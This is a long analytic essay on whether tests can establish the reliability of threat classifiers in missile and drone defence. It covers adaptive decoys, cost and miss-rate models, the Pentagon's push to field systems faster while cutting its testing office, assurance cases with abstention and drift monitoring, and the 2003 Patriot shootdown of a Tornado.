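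## The case that tests cannot cover an opponent who adapts

Unlike the gulls and cranes at a port, an enemy's decoys are there to fool the classifier, and the enemy can design new ones after studying the defence. Sceptics base their best argument on this difference. Test statistics describe future attacks only if the trials resemble a random sample of those attacks, and nobody can sample decoys that the enemy has not yet invented.

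Suppose testers show a classifier 20 kinds of decoy equally often. It rejects 19 kinds every time and labels the twentieth a threat every time, so its false alarm rate in the test is 5%. An attacker who knows which kind works will send only that kind, and the false alarm rate in the attack will be 100%. An attacker who doesn't know and picks a kind at random has a one-in-twenty chance of choosing it. How useful the 5% figure is therefore depends on how much the attacker knows about the defence and whether the attacker can build a twenty-first kind. Sceptics and their critics disagree mostly about these two questions.

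### JASON's argument

JASON is a group of independent scientists who advise the American government. Congress ordered it to study discrimination, and the Missile Defense Agency, which develops the American systems, supported the work and gave JASON full access. The report is secret, but its unclassified summary, JASON's *MDA Discrimination* (2010), became public on 3 October 2016 through the Freedom of Information Act, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2016). The summary covers the Ground-based Midcourse Defense system and the Navy's Aegis system, both of which intercept warheads in space. It is not publicly known whether either system used machine learning at the time, but the argument applies equally to written rules.

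JASON argues that an attacker with a reasonable amount of time, money, initiative and expertise can in principle field "countermeasures that the defense cannot handle at any reasonable marginal cost". Marginal cost means the extra cost of answering the extra countermeasure, excluding what the defence has already spent. Countermeasures include more than decoys, so an attacker whose decoys work badly still has other options. A warhead can manoeuvre to avoid the kill vehicle, or the attacker can launch more missiles at once than the defence can engage, which JASON calls technically the simplest method of all.

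The attacker also tends to move last. The agency had already bought its costly radars and interceptors and signed contracts it could not easily change. JASON judged the Aegis programme technically sound against a "legacy threat" that newer threats were rapidly replacing, and doubted the agency could keep up with opponents' timetables for fielding decoys. The problem has persisted. *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, the fiscal 2025 report from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), repeats the office's warning, first given in 2021, that adversaries develop threats faster than the United States develops the targets and simulations that represent them.

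Testing had not filled the gap either. JASON found that the agency had a good record of hitting test warheads, but often in conditions that did not challenge discrimination. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Decoys Used in Missile Defense Intercept Tests, 1999-2018* (2019) makes the same criticism of the midcourse system's tests. If these findings are right, a run of successful intercepts limits how high the miss rate could plausibly be against the targets the agency flew, but gives little assurance about anything else.

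JASON is more cautious than some of the people who quote it. "In principle" is an important qualification, and one of JASON's findings is that much remains to be learned about how feasible and effective countermeasures are in practice. JASON also does not put the matter in statistical terms.

The agency had heard similar criticism before, from people it sponsored. At its request, the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation, assembled a Red Team of outside scientists to think like the enemy and challenge the agency's theory of discrimination. The team began without inside knowledge of the agency's technology, roughly like an attacker relying on public information. It later received that knowledge and continued as the Black Team, roughly like an attacker with a spy. In 2006, following the Black Team's recommendations, the agency gave up some long-held assumptions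 about the threat and started new programmes. The public summary doesn't identify those assumptions, but the agency had held them through years of flight tests.

JASON wanted to make this kind of opposition permanent. It recommended an independent agency that would design countermeasures, simulate them against the national defence and, when it seemed warranted, build them and fly them in intercept tests. This is probably the best available answer to the sampling problem, but it is incomplete. The independent designers can prove that the defence has a weakness by fooling the classifier, but if they fail, other designers or a larger budget might still succeed. DOT&E recommends a cheaper method that uses parametric threats, which are simulated missiles whose properties testers can vary step by step. Testers can use these to explore a whole family of decoys at once, but only a family that the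 defender has thought of.

### Why space suits the decoy-maker

The American Physical Society's panel considered only North Korean intercontinental missiles over the next 15 years, launched singly or ten in quick succession. It left out Russia and China, as well as multiple, manoeuvring and gliding warheads. The panel concluded that American capabilities are low and will probably stay low for those 15 years. Because the exclusions all make the defender's task easier, this conclusion doesn't depend on assuming a brilliant opponent.

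Its reasoning about decoys begins with the lack of air, which lets an attacker release many balloons of aluminium-coated plastic film that add little weight. The balloons don't have to be good copies of the warhead, because the attacker can give each object a different shape, coating and way of tumbling, leaving the defence with no reference to compare them with. The attacker can instead hide the warhead inside a balloon. If the balloon is large enough, it also makes it difficult for the kill vehicle to hit the warhead squarely.

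Flight tests give the defence a chance to observe an attacker's decoys. The panel thinks an attacker might need flight tests to be confident in lookalike decoys, but might need only ground tests, indoors and unobserved, for balloons that enclose a warhead. The defence could then have no recordings of these balloons to put in a training or test set until an attacker used them.

The evidence about North Korea itself is weaker than the evidence from physics. North Korea has shown that it can deliberately break up a rocket stage. In June 2024 it tested what it called a missile with three warheads and a decoy, but South Korean military video indicates that the test probably failed. The panel cites a 2000 Union of Concerned Scientists study for its statement that balloons can mimic a warhead's radar, infrared and visible appearance. CSIS fairly complains that writers on countermeasures rely overwhelmingly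 on that study, but this doesn't show that the study is wrong.

### What one more decoy costs

Gard (2012), in *Missile Defense Intercepts in Space*, quotes a warning from the Defense Science Board, another Pentagon advisory body, that shooting at "missile junk or decoys" would have a "dramatic and devastating" effect. How devastating depends on prices. If a classifier has a false alarm rate f against a certain decoy, and the defence fires n interceptors costing c each at every object it can't rule out, then on average each extra decoy costs the defence

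f × n × c

For the midcourse system, the American Physical Society gives an n of four or five interceptors per target and a c of about $70 million per interceptor. If the classifier labels a decoy a threat only 5% of the time (f = 0.05), the expected cost to the defence is $14 million to $17.5 million per decoy. If the attacker hides the warhead and the decoys in identical balloons, no threshold separates them. To keep its miss rate at 5%, the defence must then fire at 95% of the decoys, at an expected cost of $266 million to $333 million per decoy. JASON's claim about marginal cost therefore depends on the value of f for the decoys that actually arrive. Good discrimination can make decoys uneconomical for the attacker, but testers can measure f only against the decoys they have.

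Once an attack has begun, the defense should also be measured in interceptors rather than money, because nobody can buy more in 20 minutes. At four or five per object, 44 interceptors are enough for eight to eleven objects. Ten missiles with one warhead each and no decoys would require 40 to 50.

The agency is trying to change the prices. Its Next Generation Interceptor will carry several kill vehicles, so one launch could deal with several objects. The American Physical Society reports an estimated lifetime cost of $18 billion for 31 interceptors, or more than half a billion dollars each. That includes development, so an additional one would cost less. Lieutenant General Heath Collins (2026), the agency's director, told Congress in April that the agency would deliver the new interceptor in 2030 and attempt a first intercept with a prototype low-cost interceptor in 2028. He gave no price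 for the low-cost model. If it were cheap enough, and fast enough to reach warheads in space, the defence could shoot at nearly everything, and f would matter much less.

Figures collected by CSIS make decoys look expensive for the attacker. By 1978 the United States had spent the equivalent of $9.4 billion in 2024 dollars on its main programme for penetrating defences, which developed decoys, chaff and manoeuvring warheads. By 1991 a single flight test could cost $100 million. But most of this is development, which an attacker pays for once, whereas JASON was writing about marginal cost, so both can be right. At $70 million per interceptor, $9.4 billion would buy enough interceptors for only 27 to 34 extra objects. A rich attacker planning to send dozens of convincing decoys would therefore spend less than the defender, even at American prices. For North Korea, the cost of developing the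 first good decoy may be the main obstacle.

### Combining sensors and looking for longer

A National Research Council committee gave the most detailed technical reply in 2012. It agreed that no practical defence can avoid discrimination in space, and that discrimination is the hardest part. But it thought the United States could discriminate adequately in the near term and generally stay ahead of countries like North Korea and Iran.

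Its plan was for X-band radars and the infrared sensor on the approaching interceptor to watch the same objects simultaneously for several hundred seconds, while exchanging ranked maps of what each had found. The defence would also fire, look at the result and fire again. A decoy would then have to match the warhead's radar echo, heat and motion for minutes, which is much harder than matching one measurement briefly. For example, a thin empty balloon cools faster than a heavy warhead when both pass into the Earth's shadow.

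Weiner and Rocklin's bell-curve model shows how much this could help. If two sensors separate warheads from decoys by k₁ and k₂, and their errors are independent, then together they achieve a separation of

k = √(k₁² + k₂²)

Two sensors that each have a k of 2 reach a combined k of about 2.8. With the threshold set so that misses and false alarms are equally common, both rates fall from 16% to 8%. But if identical balloons push k₁ and k₂ to zero, the combined k is also zero, and watching for longer doesn't help because averaging out the noise reveals no difference. The defender needs some difference to remain detectable, perhaps because a balloon with a warhead inside wobbles or cools differently from an empty one. The attacker has to find and remove every such difference without access to the defender's sensors, and it is not obvious which side would succeed.

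The committee called its approach "by no means a certain solution". It wrote in a footnote that there is no unequivocal answer to whether a defence can work against countermeasures, because this depends on each side's resources and on what each knows about the other's systems. Collina, in *For Missile Defense, "It Depends" Is Not Good Enough*, objected that no president could rely on such an answer, let alone pay $25 billion for it. The committee's footnote also concedes much of the sampling argument, because if effectiveness changes as the competition unfolds, a measured error rate applies only to the time of the test.

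Other critics objected to the hardware. Lewis and Postol (2012), in *Ballistic Missile Defense*, argued that the radars in the committee's plan were far too small for discrimination. Wright (2012), in *Garwin Comments on National Academies’ Missile Defense Report*, reports that the physicist Richard Garwin also raised the radar problem. The Pentagon never built the system. According to the American Physical Society, it chose gradual improvements instead, including an S-band radar in Alaska, and still lacks continuous X-band coverage. The committee's reply may be correct, but it describes a design that nobody has tested as a whole.

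One of its findings does favour the optimists. Forty years of infrared and optical recordings from flight tests had gone unanalysed, and the committee found no one at the agency who could show it the data from two programmes, the Midcourse Space Experiment and the High-Altitude Observatory 2, or explain them. Poor discrimination in 2012 was therefore partly due to neglect, which is easier to fix than a physical limit.

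### Whether a poorer attacker could manage it

CSIS's history shows that effective decoys are hard to build. The US Navy took nearly three years to deliver its first set of countermeasures for the Polaris missile, and they would not have worked against Galosh, the Soviet defence system. The jammers and chaff were designed for the wrong frequencies, and the decoys were too small for Galosh's low-frequency radars to detect. An early chaff dispenser for the Minuteman missile did not fully hide the warhead. In 1969 the US Air Force concluded that the least risky attack on a sophisticated defence used real warheads and no decoys.

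These failures came from knowing too little about the other side's sensors, and a poor country would know less than the US Navy did. The defender can also update its discrimination software without the attacker finding out, so that a decoy that took years to design no longer works. In the example of the 20 decoys, this brings the attacker back closer to guessing blindly.

The superpowers wanted high confidence, however, while a weaker state might settle for a fair chance that one warhead in ten gets through. It may not have to invent the technology either, since American intelligence judged in 1999 that Russia and China were probably willing to sell it. The Air Force preferred adding warheads to using decoys, but more warheads would also be a problem for a defence with 44 interceptors.

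Making an attacker uncertain is useful in itself. JASON wanted the defence to make countermeasures "difficult, costly, and uncertain", and the Pentagon's 2022 Missile Defense Review lists making an adversary doubt its plans as one of the system's goals. A leader who isn't sure that the missiles will get through may not launch them. But this is a stronger reason to own a defence than to rely on it. An officer deciding how many interceptors to fire needs to know the miss rate against the objects on the screen, and can't work that out from the enemy's doubts. The defender is also uncertain about how much the attacker knows.

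### Whether machine learning changes the balance

The newest reply is that software can now adapt as fast as the opponent. The American early-warning radars are getting an upgrade called Advanced Object Classification, according to DefenseScoop's *Missile Defense Agency looking to upgrade algorithms to improve object classification*. The upgrade has 37 algorithms and involves machine learning, but it is not public which of the 37 learned from data. The next version is meant to have a database of object types that the government can change for new threats without going back to the developer. Collins called the software a "huge success" in a flight test in the summer of 2025, and the agency plans to extend it to all these radars.

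This is an improvement on the slow, contract-bound agency that JASON described. Learned software may also find differences in existing radar data that engineers overlooked, which raises k without new hardware, but it cannot use a difference that the radar never recorded. A database that operators can change quickly helps only when they know what to enter. In space, they may get their first good look at a new decoy during the attack, with at most 20 or 30 minutes left. Collins did not say how often the software was right, or which decoys it faced. In its assessment for that fiscal year, DOT&E still credited the midcourse system only with stopping a small number of missiles that use "simple countermeasures".

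Lockheed Martin's *How AI is Training Radars on Emerging Drone Threats and More* describes machine learning that lets the Aegis system adapt without a lengthy software upgrade. The company's *From Earth to Orbit* says the Next Generation Interceptor is meant to learn continuously from flight and sensor data. Both are a vendor's descriptions of its own products. Upgrades are lengthy partly because the Navy certifies and tests them, and a classifier that changed every week would change faster than it could be tested. Collins's plan to offer tests at least every quarter would narrow the gap between changes and tests but not close it.

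### In the atmosphere and on the ground

JASON left out defences that intercept missiles late in flight, on the grounds that discrimination matters less there. Air drag separates many decoys from warheads by slowing lighter objects more. According to the National Academies committee, light decoys slow noticeably at altitudes of 70 to 100 kilometres. To keep pace with a warhead, a decoy has to be heavy and carry heat shielding, or use small rockets to push itself down at the right speed. These requirements raise the cost of decoys and limit the attacker's options. CSIS notes that American-built defences in Ukraine have intercepted Russian missiles equipped with countermeasures.

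Surprises can still occur within the atmosphere. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's Scud missiles tended to break up as they re-entered, and JASON describes the debris and wobbling flight as an effective, though unintended, countermeasure against the Patriot system. THAAD, an Army system that intercepts both inside and just above the atmosphere, benefits only partly from drag. The American Physical Society warns that light decoys could deceive it until the last minute of a warhead's flight.

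Opponents who use drones adapt faster than any missile designer, as the armed Gerbera shows, and past raids are not a random sample of future ones either. But the defender sees hundreds of new examples in a night and can collect the wreckage in the morning. A changed decoy may fool the classifier for days or weeks before it becomes training data, so rapid learning is most plausible against drones. The relative costs also differ from those in missile defense, because every decoy drone needs an engine and an airframe, and some interceptors are cheap.

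No force like drag separates real vehicles from dummies on the ground, but testers can easily play the opponent themselves. JASON's independent agency would need rockets and a test range in the Pacific, while a ground team can build a new dummy with plywood, paint and a few heaters. The team can then fly a drone over it, check how the classifier labels it and try again the same week.

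## The case for fielding early and learning from use

An army at war can learn what fools its software without building its own decoys, because the enemy keeps using new ones. Advocates of early fielding accept most of what sceptics say about opponents who adapt, but they see slow testing as the problem. If decoys change every few months and a test programme takes two years, the classifier that finally passes has been shown to work against decoys the enemy no longer uses. They argue that the army should field it sooner, record how it performs and correct it within days.

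Leaders of the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War (2026), take this view in an AI strategy dated 9 January. In it, Hegseth tells the armed forces to put AI in operators' hands, gather feedback within days and send out updates faster than the enemy can adapt. He writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning roughly that a late system is worse than one that doesn't yet behave quite as intended. The strategy covers all military AI, including office chatbots, and doesn't discuss threat classifiers separately.

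People are harmed while a useful system is delayed, and test reports do not count them. If a new classifier would let a city's defenders stop ten more armed drones a night, ninety days of trials would let 900 more through. Hegseth's counter-drone memorandum is meant to make this harm visible. According to Vincent, officials must record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a joint task force. This is a good argument for fielding early if the new classifier is better than the old one, but the purpose of the trials is to find that out.

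Real attacks also provide better data than staged ones because they include the enemy's actual decoys, bad weather and tired crews. Even the operational test office, DOT&E, calls the Missile Defense Agency's analysis of real engagements highly valuable for judging performance, improving software and deciding what to add to future tests.

### What speed is worth

A simple model shows why advocates care so much about days. Suppose a classifier misses a share m₀ of armed drones when it is up to date and a larger share m₁ after the enemy changes the design. If the enemy does this every T days and the defence needs d days to catch up, the average miss rate is

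m₀ + (m₁ − m₀) × d/T

With m₀ at 5%, m₁ at 50% and a new design every 90 days, a defence that updates in a week misses 8.5% on average. One that needs 60 days misses 35%, and one that needs 90 days or more never catches up.

Rushed updates could add many errors without cancelling this advantage. Suppose the developers release a new version every week with few checks, and one version in ten misses half of all armed drones until the next release. The average miss rate would rise to about 13%, still far below 35%.

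The model assumes that someone notices a bad version within the week and that missed drones are the only harm. If a faulty update labels an airliner a threat, the next release comes too late. The model is also of little use for warheads in space, where there may be no earlier raid to learn from. The enemy can also make T shorter. Militarnyi's *Russia Gives Drone Developers Access to a Large Video Dataset* reports that Russia's defence ministry, too, has built a service that gives its drone developers combat data.

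### The update cycle, step by step

Ukraine has gone furthest in organising this kind of learning. On its secure Brave1 Dataroom platform, companies train and check machine-learning models on visual and thermal images of aerial targets. Ukrainian forces collected the images in combat with various sensors, in different weather and at different times of day. More than 100 Ukrainian companies have access, according to *Development of interceptor drones*, which relays the defence ministry's announcement. A second platform, Avengers Labs, holds 5 million frames. *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that up to 12 British firms may train models there without taking the data away. The ministry did not say whether the labels separate decoys from armed drones, or how anyone checks a new version of a model before it goes back to the front.

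To learn from use, the system first has to save the sensor data, the classifier's score and the software version for every object it tracked, including those the crew ignored. Suppose 500 armed drones and 500 decoys arrive, and the classifier gets 5% of each wrong. It flags 475 armed drones and 25 decoys. If the crew shoots at those 500 objects and records nothing else, the log will omit the 25 armed drones that the classifier labelled harmless, unless someone traces an explosion back to a track. To find such errors, investigators also need to examine a random sample of the objects that the classifier dismissed.

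The recordings must then reach the people who can use them. Patriot batteries have fought in Ukraine, but DOT&E says it has no access to the Army's data on how they performed.

Next, someone has to establish what each object was. Wreckage usually settles the matter for a drone, unless it fell into the sea or the interceptor set off the warhead. In space there is no wreckage to collect, and analysts have only the sensor data. Labelling errors also limit how finely testers can measure improvement. If the classifier is wrong a share q of the time, the labels are wrong a share e of the time, and the two kinds of error are unrelated, the classifier will appear to be wrong in

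q(1 − e) + e(1 − q)

of cases. With 5% of labels wrong, a classifier with a 2% error rate appears to have one of 6.8%, and a classifier twice as good appears to have one of 5.9%. A worse problem arises if a busy analyst simply accepts the classifier's answer as the label. The two then agree on every mistake, and the measured error rate falls to zero.

Retraining is probably the quickest step, but it can also go wrong. A network that trains only on last week's drones can stop recognising older ones, so developers mix old examples with new. But 40 images of a new drone will barely change a network that also trains on 100,000 images of older types. If developers count each new image many times over, the network may learn the background of those 40 images instead of the drone. The enemy can also exploit retraining by flying a harmless design for weeks, until the defence has retrained on it, and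 then putting explosives in the next batch.

The developers then replay the same recordings through the old and new versions to check for regressions, which are cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Suppose the old version misses 50 of 1,000 recorded threats and the new one misses 40. The new version may have fixed 30 old misses and introduced 20 new ones. If all 20 are jet-powered drones, the enemy will eventually discover that the system misses them. Even the overall gain is uncertain, because if two equally good versions disagreed on 50 threats, the split would favour the new one at least this much about one time in ten. A replay also can't show how a crew would have reacted to different labels, or where the sensor would have pointed next.

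Finally, the new version goes back to the troops. Careful managers send it to a few units first, tell crews what has changed and keep the old version ready. Labelling and checking take most of the time, so managers who promise fixes within days will be tempted to cut those steps short.

The American counterpart is slower. The Army's THAAD system helped defend Israel against Iranian and Houthi missiles in fiscal 2025. DOT&E reports that the Missile Defense Agency has been updating the radar's hardware and software and the fire-control software in response to real engagements. It is not publicly known whether any of that software uses machine learning. DOT&E adds that the updates should go through appropriate operational testing.

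### How an update wears out old evidence

DOT&E's remark points to the main technical objection, which is that testers have to show after every update how much of the evidence from earlier trials still applies.

The regression check lets testers carry over some of the evidence from the old version. The new version's miss rate can't exceed the old version's miss rate plus the share of threats that the old version catches but the new one misses. Suppose the old version caught all 59 real threats in its test, so testers are 95% confident that its miss rate is below 5%. They then replay 299 other recorded threats and find none that the old version caught and the new one missed, so they are 95% confident that the share of such threats is below 1%. Together, the two results put the new version's miss rate below 6%, but with only 90% confidence, because either result could be a fluke.

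If the developers make ten updates and compare each version only with the one before, the limit on the miss rate rises to 15% and the guaranteed confidence falls to 45%. The software may have improved every time, but nobody could show it from this evidence. Testers can avoid this by comparing each new version with the one that passed the live trials. They still need separate recordings that the developers haven't used for retraining, and the recorded threats have to resemble those in the trials. The original trials provide no evidence about a drone that the enemy introduced last month, yet updates for new threats like this matter most.

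The Pentagon could save time without skipping tests by automating checks, which can make frequent testing easier, and by adapting its safety rules for crewless systems. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy* describes a 2026 Pentagon instruction that connects operational evaluation to the automated pipelines that programmes use to build and release software, with test planning early in development. *Safe and Effective* (2025), by the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes adapting the test safety rules to run trials more efficiently, because a crewless system that fails in a trial endangers fewer people than a crewed aircraft would.

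### The Pentagon chooses speed

Hegseth's January strategy goes further by listing test and evaluation among the "blockers" to rapid fielding and creating a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by law. The board can't waive operational tests that Congress has required, but it could presumably waive parts of Manual 5000.101 and Directive 3000.09, which are department policy.

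The Pentagon also plans to judge autonomous weapons partly by how they perform in combat. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes an October letter from two officials behind Project Agincourt, the Pentagon's autonomous weapons programme. They write that the Pentagon will use competitions, exercises and combat performance to decide which systems to expand and which to drop. They don't say in the letter when operational testing will begin.

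The Missile Defense Agency has taken a more cautious route. DOT&E rejected the agency's test plan in December 2024 because the plan lacked resources for future flight tests. In fiscal 2025 the agency began redesigning its programme around more frequent tests. It has full funding to replace one major test ship and partial funding to replace a second, but it doesn't expect the ships to be fully operational until fiscal 2030 and 2031.

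### Fewer people to check

The Pentagon had already shrunk the office that would have to judge all these updates. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, Hegseth's memorandum of 27 May 2025, limited DOT&E to 30 civilian and 15 military posts and ended its contractor support within seven days. He justified the cuts by citing an internal review that found redundant and non-essential functions, which the law did not require and which slowed weapons delivery. He estimated the savings at more than $300 million a year. The office cost about $377 million a year to run, according to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office*.

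The Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined the results in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on 30 June. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* reports that the testing office had 126 authorised civilian posts before the cut, 106 of them filled. The number later recovered to 45. GAO found that the reorganisation streamlined some processes but left staff with more programmes than they could handle, some in unfamiliar fields. The end of contractor support cut off access to test data for about two months.

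The cuts may have affected missile defence and AI more than most fields. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that they abolished two directorates, one for missile defence and one for emerging technologies. A new space and strategic area, which had nine civilian posts in January 2026, may have taken over some of the work.

The number of programmes DOT&E oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because some had finished testing or ended. The gap in oversight is widest in the middle tier of acquisition, a fast route that lets programmes bypass many of the usual steps. In February 2026 DOT&E oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on this route. The services may well have tested the other 95 or so themselves, and there is no public count of how many contain a threat classifier. But DOT&E staff told GAO that the services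 could use the route to avoid operational and live-fire testing. GAO identified a higher risk of hidden faults but did not report a case of troops receiving a weapon with one.

The Pentagon gave GAO only technical comments on the draft. Its fullest answer is still Hegseth's general argument, from a speech in November 2025: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." This makes sense if faults show up quickly in use and someone can fix them. It is much weaker for a missile defence that may have to work the first time. The complaint about slow testing has independent support from GAO, which found in December 2025 that the policies for the Pentagon's main acquisition routes largely did not provide for involving testers early or testing in repeated rounds. That is a reason to reorganise testing, though, and a smaller test office will find it harder to join projects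 early.

Two measures since then have made partial corrections, but neither reverses the January strategy. The defence act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to request enough money for DOT&E to carry out its legal duties, according to a letter to Hegseth from the Office of Senator Warren (2026). The White House memorandum of June orders rigorous testing of national-security AI and a plan for an AI test range, but it also tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment.

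By the end of July 2026 the Pentagon had also taken DOT&E's unclassified annual reports off the public internet. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) repeats an official's explanation that adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. The worry is reasonable, since a decoy designer would want to know which countermeasures the tests left out. But the office already kept its more sensitive missile defence findings in a separate classified report, and the public version was one of the few places where outsiders could learn that THAAD's updates still needed testing.

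## The case for limiting what the classifier decides

A commander who needs a new classifier before anyone knows all its faults can also limit what it decides. Supporters of this approach would let the classifier decide only in conditions where there is evidence that it works, monitor it while it runs, and leave everything else to a person or a simpler rule. They don't expect a test set or a log of past raids to prove that a classifier is reliable in general.

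Major General Luke Cropsey, who oversees the US Air Force's command-and-control programmes, makes a similar case in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. He says narrow uses let operators second-guess the software, because they still have a good idea of what the results should look like. The article also describes an experiment in which an AI algorithm took 10 seconds to propose a way to attack a target, while a person took 16 minutes. It is not clear whether the algorithm used machine learning. Some of its proposals used infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather. An officer who had seen the forecast could catch that mistake, but it is less obvious that an officer could catch a mislabelled drone.

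### An assurance case for a drone classifier

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is fit for a stated use. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, several of whom work in the Pentagon's AI office, propose that the Pentagon build one for each of its AI systems. The main claim in each case would be that the system achieves its purpose without unacceptable risk "while operating within its defined scope". Developers would have to state where a classifier works, but would not have to show that it works everywhere.

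Suppose a town's defenders have a thermal camera, some interceptor drones and a learned classifier that labels each incoming drone "armed" or "decoy". The crew is allowed to ignore a drone that the classifier labels a decoy, unless it is heading for the power station. The case for using the classifier this way might look as follows.

| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The classifier labels at most 5% of armed drones as decoys |
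| Operating envelope | Known types of propeller drone, within two kilometres of the camera, without fog or rain, with one named version of the software |
| Evidence | 59 armed drones from separate flights, none of them mislabelled, with types confirmed from wreckage |
| Argument | The 59 are a random sample of the armed drones that came within the envelope in the past two months, and next month's will resemble them |
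| What would defeat it | Explosives in a familiar decoy, a retrained network, a damaged lens, or a biased way of collecting wreckage |

With 59 successes and no failures, the defenders can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 5%, but only if the argument holds. Richard, Frase and colleagues warn in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) that claims and evidence without a sound argument give only the appearance of assurance. In this example, the argument fails if the wreckage comes only from drones that the crew shot down because the classifier labelled them armed. Like a combat log that leaves out the dismissed drones, that sample would omit the armed drones the classifier missed, so a classifier that missed half of all armed drones would also have a perfect record.

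The exception for the power station limits the damage if the case is wrong. Suppose a fifth of 500 armed drones and a fifth of 500 decoys head for the station. A classifier that gets 5% of each kind wrong would dismiss 25 armed drones, including five heading for the station. Under the exception, the crew shoots at those five as well, but also at 95 decoys that the classifier had correctly dismissed. That is 19 wasted shots for each additional armed drone stopped, which is worthwhile with cheap interceptors but far too expensive with Patriots.

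A narrow envelope makes the claim easier to defend but less useful, and the enemy may attack outside it. For example, an enemy who learns that the defenders can't rely on the classifier in fog can wait for fog. The boundary is also hard to locate. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) cites findings that AI models often fail at the edges of their competence and that people struggle to predict where those edges are. The stated envelope should therefore be smaller than the range of conditions testers tried.

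Richard and colleagues recommend giving evidence an expiry condition and making a named person responsible for the remaining uncertainty. Their study reviews 240 testing practices for agentic AI, which plans and acts in several steps, and it excludes ordinary classifiers. But an expiry condition suits a drone classifier at least as well. The town's case might lapse after 60 days, or as soon as someone finds wreckage of an unlisted type.

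### Noticing when the evidence no longer applies

The crew also needs a warning when a particular drone falls outside the envelope. One method measures how far each new object lies from the training examples. For an object with measurements x₁, x₂ and x₃, and training examples with averages μ and standard deviations σ, the software computes

d² = ((x₁ − μ₁)/σ₁)² + ((x₂ − μ₂)/σ₂)² + ((x₃ − μ₃)/σ₃)²

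If the measurements vary independently along bell curves, only 1% of familiar drones score above 11.3, so developers can set an alert there. Suppose familiar drones fly at 180 kilometres an hour on average, with a standard deviation of 10. A jet-powered drone at 400 is 22 standard deviations away, and its speed alone adds 484 to the score. But a decoy with explosives hidden in an unchanged airframe scores like any other decoy, because the measurements don't reveal what is inside. Developers often apply the same idea to a neural network's internal numbers, but a network trained to separate two kinds of drone may have discarded the detail that would reveal a third.

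A classifier can also abstain, which means giving no label and passing the object to a person. Let p be the probability that a drone is armed, M the harm from missing an armed one, F the cost of wasting a shot and H the cost of asking a person. Dismissing the drone has an expected cost of pM, and shooting at it has an expected cost of (1 − p)F. Asking is the cheapest choice when

H/M < p < 1 − H/F

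With M at 100, F at 5 and H at 1, the classifier should abstain whenever p is between 1% and 80%. This rule depends on an accurate p, and a classifier can be wrong with high confidence about an object unlike anything in its training data.

Abstaining can also make a classifier look better without improving the defence. Suppose a classifier gets 50 of 1,000 drones wrong, and its developers then let it abstain on the 200 hardest, which include 40 of the 50 errors. Its error rate falls from 5% of all the drones to 1.25% of the 800 it still classifies. But someone has to judge the other 200, and a person who gets a fifth of them wrong makes 40 mistakes, which brings the total back to 50. Testers should therefore report how often a classifier abstains and how well people do on the cases it passes to them. They should also check whether crews can keep up. If a crew can judge two drones a minute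 and a new enemy design causes six abstentions a minute, the queue grows by four drones every minute.

When the classifier abstains and nobody is free to decide, the defence needs a fallback mode. Browne and Bailey would check that one exists before calling a system ready. For the town, the simplest fallback is to treat every unlabelled drone as armed. An enemy can exploit this rule by sending strange-looking decoys until the defenders run out of interceptors. The rule is also dangerous wherever friendly aircraft fly. Holding fire there would protect those aircraft, but it would be the wrong response to a missile. Crews also need to practise in fallback mode so that they are skilled at it when the software performs badly.

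The simplest form of drift monitoring compares this week's measurements with last month's. It doesn't require knowing what each drone really was, but an alarm may only mean that the enemy has sent more decoys. A better version counts confirmed errors. Suppose investigators confirm 70 armed drones a week, chosen without regard to how the classifier labeled them. At a miss rate of 5%, they expect three or four misses. An alarm set at nine misses would go off by chance in fewer than one week in a hundred. If the miss rate jumped to 20%, the alarm would go off in any given week with a probability of about 95%. By then, the classifier would have dismissed about 14 of that week's 70 confirmed armed drones as decoys.

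Of these checks, only the count of confirmed errors would catch a hidden change in a familiar object, and it would do so too late for the first victims. So the plan depends heavily on the person who looks at the screen.

### The Patriot crews of 2003

The best-documented combat cases did not involve machine learning. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American Patriot system used written rules to classify objects. The Cove lists speed, range, altitude and angle of descent among the properties the system analysed.

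Late on 22 March a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot crew's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for them. The crew sent a coded radio challenge, known as IFF ("identification friend or foe"), and got no reply. They fired, killing both airmen. According to the British inquiry's findings in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the crew had about one minute to decide. (The Cove puts the time from classification to destruction at three minutes, which includes the Patriot missile's flight.) The inquiry also found that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

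The inquiry found that the rules were far too broad. Engineers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of the narrower threat known to exist in Iraq. The Army had trained its crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, but had done little to teach them to recognise false alarms. The Tornado's IFF had a fault that its crew didn't know about, and the battery lacked the codes for a second IFF mode that coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought that a wider view of the airspace would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

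The American investigation reached a compatible conclusion. According to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. A person could have prevented the mistake but did not, despite acting as the Army had taught.

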